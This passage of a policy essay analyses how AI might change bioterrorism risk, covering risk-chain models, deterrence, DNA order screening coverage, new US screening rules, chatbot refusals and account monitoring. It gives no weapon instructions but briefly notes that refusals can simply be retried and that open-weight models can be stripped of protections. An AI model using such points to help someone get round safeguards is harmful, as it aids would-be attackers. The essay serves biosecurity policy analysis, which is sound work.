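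The worked example nearly matches the forecasters' answer without any change in confidence. If graduates and others became five times as skilled, while specialists' skill and everyone's attempt rates stayed the same, the risk would rise by a factor of 2.2, from 0.17% to 0.38%. The forecasters may therefore have expected little effect on attempts. But their question also covered accidents and other causes that more skilled novices would not affect, so they could have expected more attempts and still given the same answer.

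Several models of this kind divide an attack into steps and multiply the chances of completing each. Sandberg and Nelson described such a "risk chain" in 2020. Both Righetti and Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, draw on their work. As an illustration, Walsh treated the accuracy scores from OpenAI's 2024 planning trial as the chances of completing five steps. Walsh assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, which gave an expected toll of 500 deaths without a chatbot and 1,700 with one.

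The trial found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. An average improvement of 28% at each of five steps makes the final result 3.4 times as high, so multiplying across steps can turn modest differences, possibly due to chance, into a large one. Walsh calls the scenario theoretical and notes that planning an attack differs from carrying it out. The calculation also doesn't estimate how many attempts would occur each year, which the yearly risk would depend on. Its 1,700 deaths are the expected result of one attempt.

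### Should anyone trust these numbers?

Peppin and colleagues describe research on AI and biological risk as new, often speculative and limited in its methods. Righetti acknowledges similar problems and says some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. Experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

The wording of a forecast can matter as much as the number. In a 2005 survey by US Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Such an attack did happen if the chlorine bombs used in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 count, but not if only mass-casualty attacks do.

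The historical record is also a weak test of the estimates. If the true risk of an epidemic were 0.15% a year, the chance of going thirty years without one would be 96%. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance would still be 74%. Thirty years without an epidemic would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent can understate the risk, because someone who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably also better than average at planning. Righetti raises $O$ to allow for this, using judgement rather than a formula. One reviewer found the two kinds of success "too intertwined" to separate.

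These models may compare risks better than they measure them, but only if errors in the assumed attempt rates affect every group by the same proportion. If everyone's attempt rate were a tenth of what Righetti assumes, the risk would be a tenth as high both with and without AI, and the rise would still be eightfold. If specialists' rate is right but non-specialists try only a thirtieth as often, in line with the appendix, the AI scenario would raise the risk from 0.12% to 0.28%, a little more than double. If instead the original rates for non-specialists are right, but Amodei is right about specialists and they are a tenth as likely as graduates to try, the risk would rise from 0.05% to 1.14%, or about 21 times. Both calculations assume the same gain in skill and the same doubling of non-specialists' attempts, so the whole difference comes from assumptions about who was willing before AI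 arrived.

Another approach is to predict what an attack would look like instead of how likely it is. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), which Juelich co-wrote, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. A single attack could prove such predictions wrong, which it could not do for a forecast of 1% a year. Whether the first attacker was a trained biologist or a novice would also be some evidence about whose attempt rate matters most.

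## What would follow for safeguards if confidence matters?

If people decide whether to attack partly by judging their chances of success, a safeguard can prevent attacks it could not physically stop. A burglar who sees an alarm box may walk away even if a skilled burglar could disable the alarm. Strategists call this *deterrence by denial*, which means discouraging an attack by making it look likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens the attacker with consequences afterwards. In the decision rule, denial lowers $p$ and the threat of punishment raises $C$.

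War on the Rocks points out that whether deterrence works depends on what the attacker thinks he stands to gain and lose. A defence that nobody has heard of can stop an attempt but can't discourage one. People may also be discouraged by a weak defence with a strong reputation, until someone shows that it is weak.

Mair and Mair argue that safeguards don't have to completely block any single step towards a biological weapon, because each added obstacle leaves fewer people able or willing to continue. They also suggest that safeguards deter best before a project begins. A modest smallpox vaccination programme probably wouldn't stop someone who already had the virus from using it, but it might lead someone without the virus to decide that getting it wasn't worth the trouble.

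### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order, and some screen both the orders and the customers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that this screening can work even if some companies don't do it, as long as buyers can't tell which ones. Its model is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it.

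The comparison with LoJack is too optimistic in one respect. If 2% of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 50 cars has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that has one. Someone who needs only one or two DNA orders would face very little risk if 2% of orders were screened, so screening has to be far more common than LoJack was.

IFP's essay accepts this and sets a target of 80% of suppliers. The target draws on a model of a buyer who may give up beforehand, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. A simpler version shows what matters. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, a share $c$ of suppliers use it, and the buyer picks suppliers at random. Each order then gets through with probability $s = 1 - 0.9c$. If each failed order has a chance $r$ of ending the project, through arrest or loss of nerve, his chance of eventually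 succeeding is

$$\frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

| Suppliers that screen | Half of failed orders end the project | Every failed order ends the project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 18% | 10% |

If failure never ends the project ($r = 0$), the buyer eventually succeeds, so refusing orders without reporting them only delays a persistent attacker. The first 20% of coverage achieves much less than the last 20%. IFP's essay likewise finds that patchy screening achieves almost nothing and that the benefit grows quickly once coverage exceeds 50–60%.

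These are the buyer's real chances, but deterrence depends on what he believes his chances are. Someone who believes the 44% figure and gives the rest of his project a 10% chance of working would put his overall chance at about 4%, which might be too low for him to start. Someone who thinks he knows a careless supplier would not be discouraged.

#### The new American rules

Screening of DNA orders in the United States has been mostly voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, the head of one DNA company calls the industry's scheme useful but "largely an honor system". A 2024 federal framework set conditions for research grants but let suppliers attest to their own compliance. The government ordered its replacement in 2025.

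The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Scientists with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers and orders, keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders. The screening services they use must also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

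In the model, the reporting rule raises $r$, and testing screening systems makes them catch more. But the policy doesn't apply to people without federal funding, who presumably include most would-be attackers. They benefit from this gap unless suppliers choose to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes suppliers will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. NTI wants Congress to cover all buyers, and bills in both chambers would move in that direction.

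Certification may also weaken the uncertainty that IFP's argument depends on. Scientists need to know which suppliers qualify, and attackers could use a list of them to work out which suppliers have no certificate. A rule for the whole market would avoid this problem, because an attacker would have to assume that any American supplier might screen.

American rules alone can't reach the 80% target. By the essay's count, the United States has 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Even perfect compliance in all three would cover about 70%, so the target also depends on suppliers elsewhere. As of June 2026, the EU's proposed Biotech Act included screening, New Zealand had introduced legislation and the UK had made mandatory screening a priority. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may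 adopt American standards to keep their American customers. According to IFP's essay, at least one German supplier has already bought a better screening tool for that reason.

### Refusals

A chatbot's refusal is like a rejected DNA order, except that trying again takes almost no effort. A refusal alone is therefore a weak deterrent to anyone persistent. It works better if the user thinks repeated attempts will get him noticed, or if he has no other source of help.

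Governments have mostly left companies to decide what their models refuse. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mainly require developers to document and disclose how they manage these risks and don't prescribe specific technical protections.

OpenAI announced new restrictions on 30 October 2026 that could affect attackers' confidence as well as their skill. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and comparisons of how much harm they did. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

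These limits make sense if famous attacks encourage imitators by showing that a method works. They probably do less to counter the effect of the original news coverage, which reaches far more people. They also hinder historians, journalists and others with good reasons to compare attacks.

A chatbot could also briefly and truthfully say that most known attempts at mass-casualty weapons have failed. This might lower a user's confidence without giving the detailed list of problems that would help a capable attacker, though nobody seems to have tested whether it does. Exaggerating the difficulty would be a mistake, because a user who noticed the exaggeration might stop believing the chatbot's accurate warnings too.

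### Monitoring accounts and telling the police

OpenAI says it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. It also gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the cases were real threats or whether any involved a mass-casualty weapon. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. Publishing the number of referrals, but not exactly what triggers them, could deter people in the same way that hidden transmitters in cars deter thieves.

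The pressure to report comes largely from a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) describes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's user killed eight people at home and at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI says the conversations had not met its threshold for reporting, which is higher than its threshold for suspension. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April.

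Nobody has shown that a report would have prevented the attack. But suspending a user without reporting him can be the worst combination for deterrence. He learns that the company has noticed him, and when nothing else happens, he may conclude that being noticed is harmless.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. The case centres on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). In October, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI was also contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting.

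정 notes that victims may accuse a company of negligence if it doesn't report a threat, while users may accuse it of violating their privacy if it does. A company that searches for dangerous conversations may also take on more legal responsibility than one that doesn't. The law could therefore discourage monitoring unless it makes clear when companies must report and protects those that report in good faith.

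#### Innocent users

Monitoring flags many harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. An automated filter that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the plotters flagged, 81 plotters and 1,000 innocent people would remain. If the company reported all of them to the police, more than nine in ten reports would be about innocent people.

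The numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has this problem. One way to address it is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might lead only to more cautious answers, while a specific threat against a named target might lead to a call to the police. This greatly reduces the harm of a false alarm but doesn't eliminate it. People who know that someone may read their conversations may also stop asking for help with violent thoughts, including some who might have accepted it.

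A suspicious DNA order is stronger evidence for the police than an angry conversation, because few people have an innocent reason to buy dangerous genetic material and those who do can usually prove it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, call ways of passing signs of misuse to the police an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and limits on access. Combining data from chats and purchases could also help, but it would intrude further on privacy and need strict rules about who could search the data.

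### Should experts warn the public?

Public warnings have the opposite problem to a hidden defence, because attackers can hear them too. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and security experts in calling for mandatory DNA screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces their letter, in which they warned of a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Within weeks, US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted that warning in a letter pressing the White House on the risk.

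The new screening policy followed in November. The warning may have helped, though a 2025 executive order had already required a policy and the government was 15 months late. IFP's essay gives another reason to speak openly: many DNA suppliers don't screen, partly because they consider the risk small. If experts stay quiet, the people who could build defences may see no need for them.

The argument for restraint in public warnings is that they can draw attackers' attention to a method, as American warnings did for al-Qaeda if Zawahiri's 1999 memo is accurate. Transformer quotes Amodei warning about what would happen if malicious people had "an easy way to kill millions of people". He was describing a future danger, but someone looking for encouragement might think he meant that an easy way already exists.

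Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the number of attempts and their chance of success. Suppose a warning leads to 20% more attempts but also to a defence that halves their chance of success. The risk falls by 40%, since $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. If the defence never arrives, the risk rises by 20%. Timing also matters, because a warning reaches attackers at once while defences take years.

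The general idea that AI could help with biological weapons is so familiar that another article repeating it probably adds little to anyone's confidence. Specific claims about which method has become easy, or which safeguard has failed, could add much more. Experts can explain why a defence is necessary without making such claims, and they can mention how often past attempts failed.

Withholding test results also has drawbacks. IFP's essay says that three studies tested whether suppliers would catch dangerous orders, and that nobody has published them, partly to keep attackers guessing. Outsiders therefore can't check the essay's claim that the studies confirm screening is inadequate. Secrecy can also protect careless companies from embarrassment. A reasonable compromise would be to give the full results to regulators and the suppliers concerned, and publish them once the suppliers have fixed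 the problems. Disclosure may also encourage companies to fix problems, since those in the Government Accountability Office's chatbot test say they have improved their safeguards.

### What evaluators could add

Tests of AI models rarely specify what kind of attacker they are meant to represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some describe an attacker's education, budget and schedule, others use labels such as "terrorists", and several don't describe an attacker at all. Two companies may therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers.

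The paper proposes that evaluators choose a level for each of six attributes of the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. A small extremist cell might have little money but considerable knowledge and patience. The paper describes choosing these levels in advance as especially urgent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't recall a model after discovering that the tests assumed the wrong attacker.

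All six attributes describe the attacker's means, so a profile could usefully add what he wants, what he would do instead, and how likely success would have to look before he tried. Evaluators would often have to guess, but stating their guesses would let others test how much the conclusion depends on them. A profile could also describe his patience, since an attacker who has six months available may not be willing to spend them on a failing project.

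Uplift trials could measure some of this directly, using harmless tasks:

- **Confidence.** Participants could estimate their chance of finishing before they start, after each setback and at the end. Comparing these estimates with the results would show whether AI makes people more confident and whether they are right to be.
- **Persistence.** Organisers could pay mainly for results and let people leave whenever they liked. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring recovery from failure separately from planning and laboratory skill, which would also show whether AI keeps people going after a setback.
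- **Choice of method.** Participants could choose between an easy task with a $50 prize and a hard one with a $500 prize. If the tasks take equal effort, someone who cares only about the expected prize should choose the hard one when he thinks it is at least a tenth as likely to succeed. If AI leads more people to choose it, AI has probably raised their confidence in the hard task more than in the easy one.

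Chan and colleagues also want results reported separately for different kinds of user, which matters for confidence because the same chatbot might discourage a novice and reassure a trained biologist. These trials could test whether AI changes people's willingness to attempt difficult work, but they couldn't show how many people want to commit mass murder. Their results also might not apply to committed attackers, since someone who gives up on a $500 prize might persist for a cause.

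### Attackers who would not be deterred

Threats of prison are nearly useless against lone actors who expect to die or for whom the attempt is itself the goal. Denial has a better chance, because someone who doesn't fear death may still care about failing, and even if a safeguard doesn't discourage him, it can still stop him. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or tracing an attack to its source, as another deterrent. It should work on a state or a scientist who hopes to escape blame. But reliable attribution could make an epidemic more attractive to someone who wants fame, because people would know he caused it.

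Attackers may also switch methods, as terrorists did when airports installed metal detectors. If a safeguard leads someone to plan a bombing instead of an epidemic, people may still die, but probably far fewer. Switching to another route to the same weapon would be worse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns, according to 王, that the new American rules leave open other ways of making dangerous pathogens and don't cover machines already in laboratories. This is a good reason to protect several routes at once, but the easiest one is worth closing even if others stay open, since every extra difficulty should discourage someone.

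Insiders are harder to deter because they may already have the materials and a legitimate reason to ask for help. The anthrax letters probably came from an insider. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on AI models less effective against them. Laboratories would therefore have to rely more on their own controls, such as requiring two people to be present for the most dangerous work.

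Open-weight models are the most serious problem for refusals and monitoring. A user can run one privately, remove its protections and make as many attempts as they like without anyone knowing. Switching to one takes some skill, and impulsive people may not bother. Monitoring popular chatbots would therefore still catch some of them, but it would tend to miss the careful people who are most likely to succeed.

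Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which AI model a buyer has consulted, which is a strong argument for putting safeguards on physical materials. But this protection may not last. Monrad and colleagues say that advances in AI and in DNA assembly have already forced them to change their plans, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would save lives in a natural epidemic too, and by reducing the harm an attacker could expect to cause, they might discourage even someone whose use of AI nobody can monitor.
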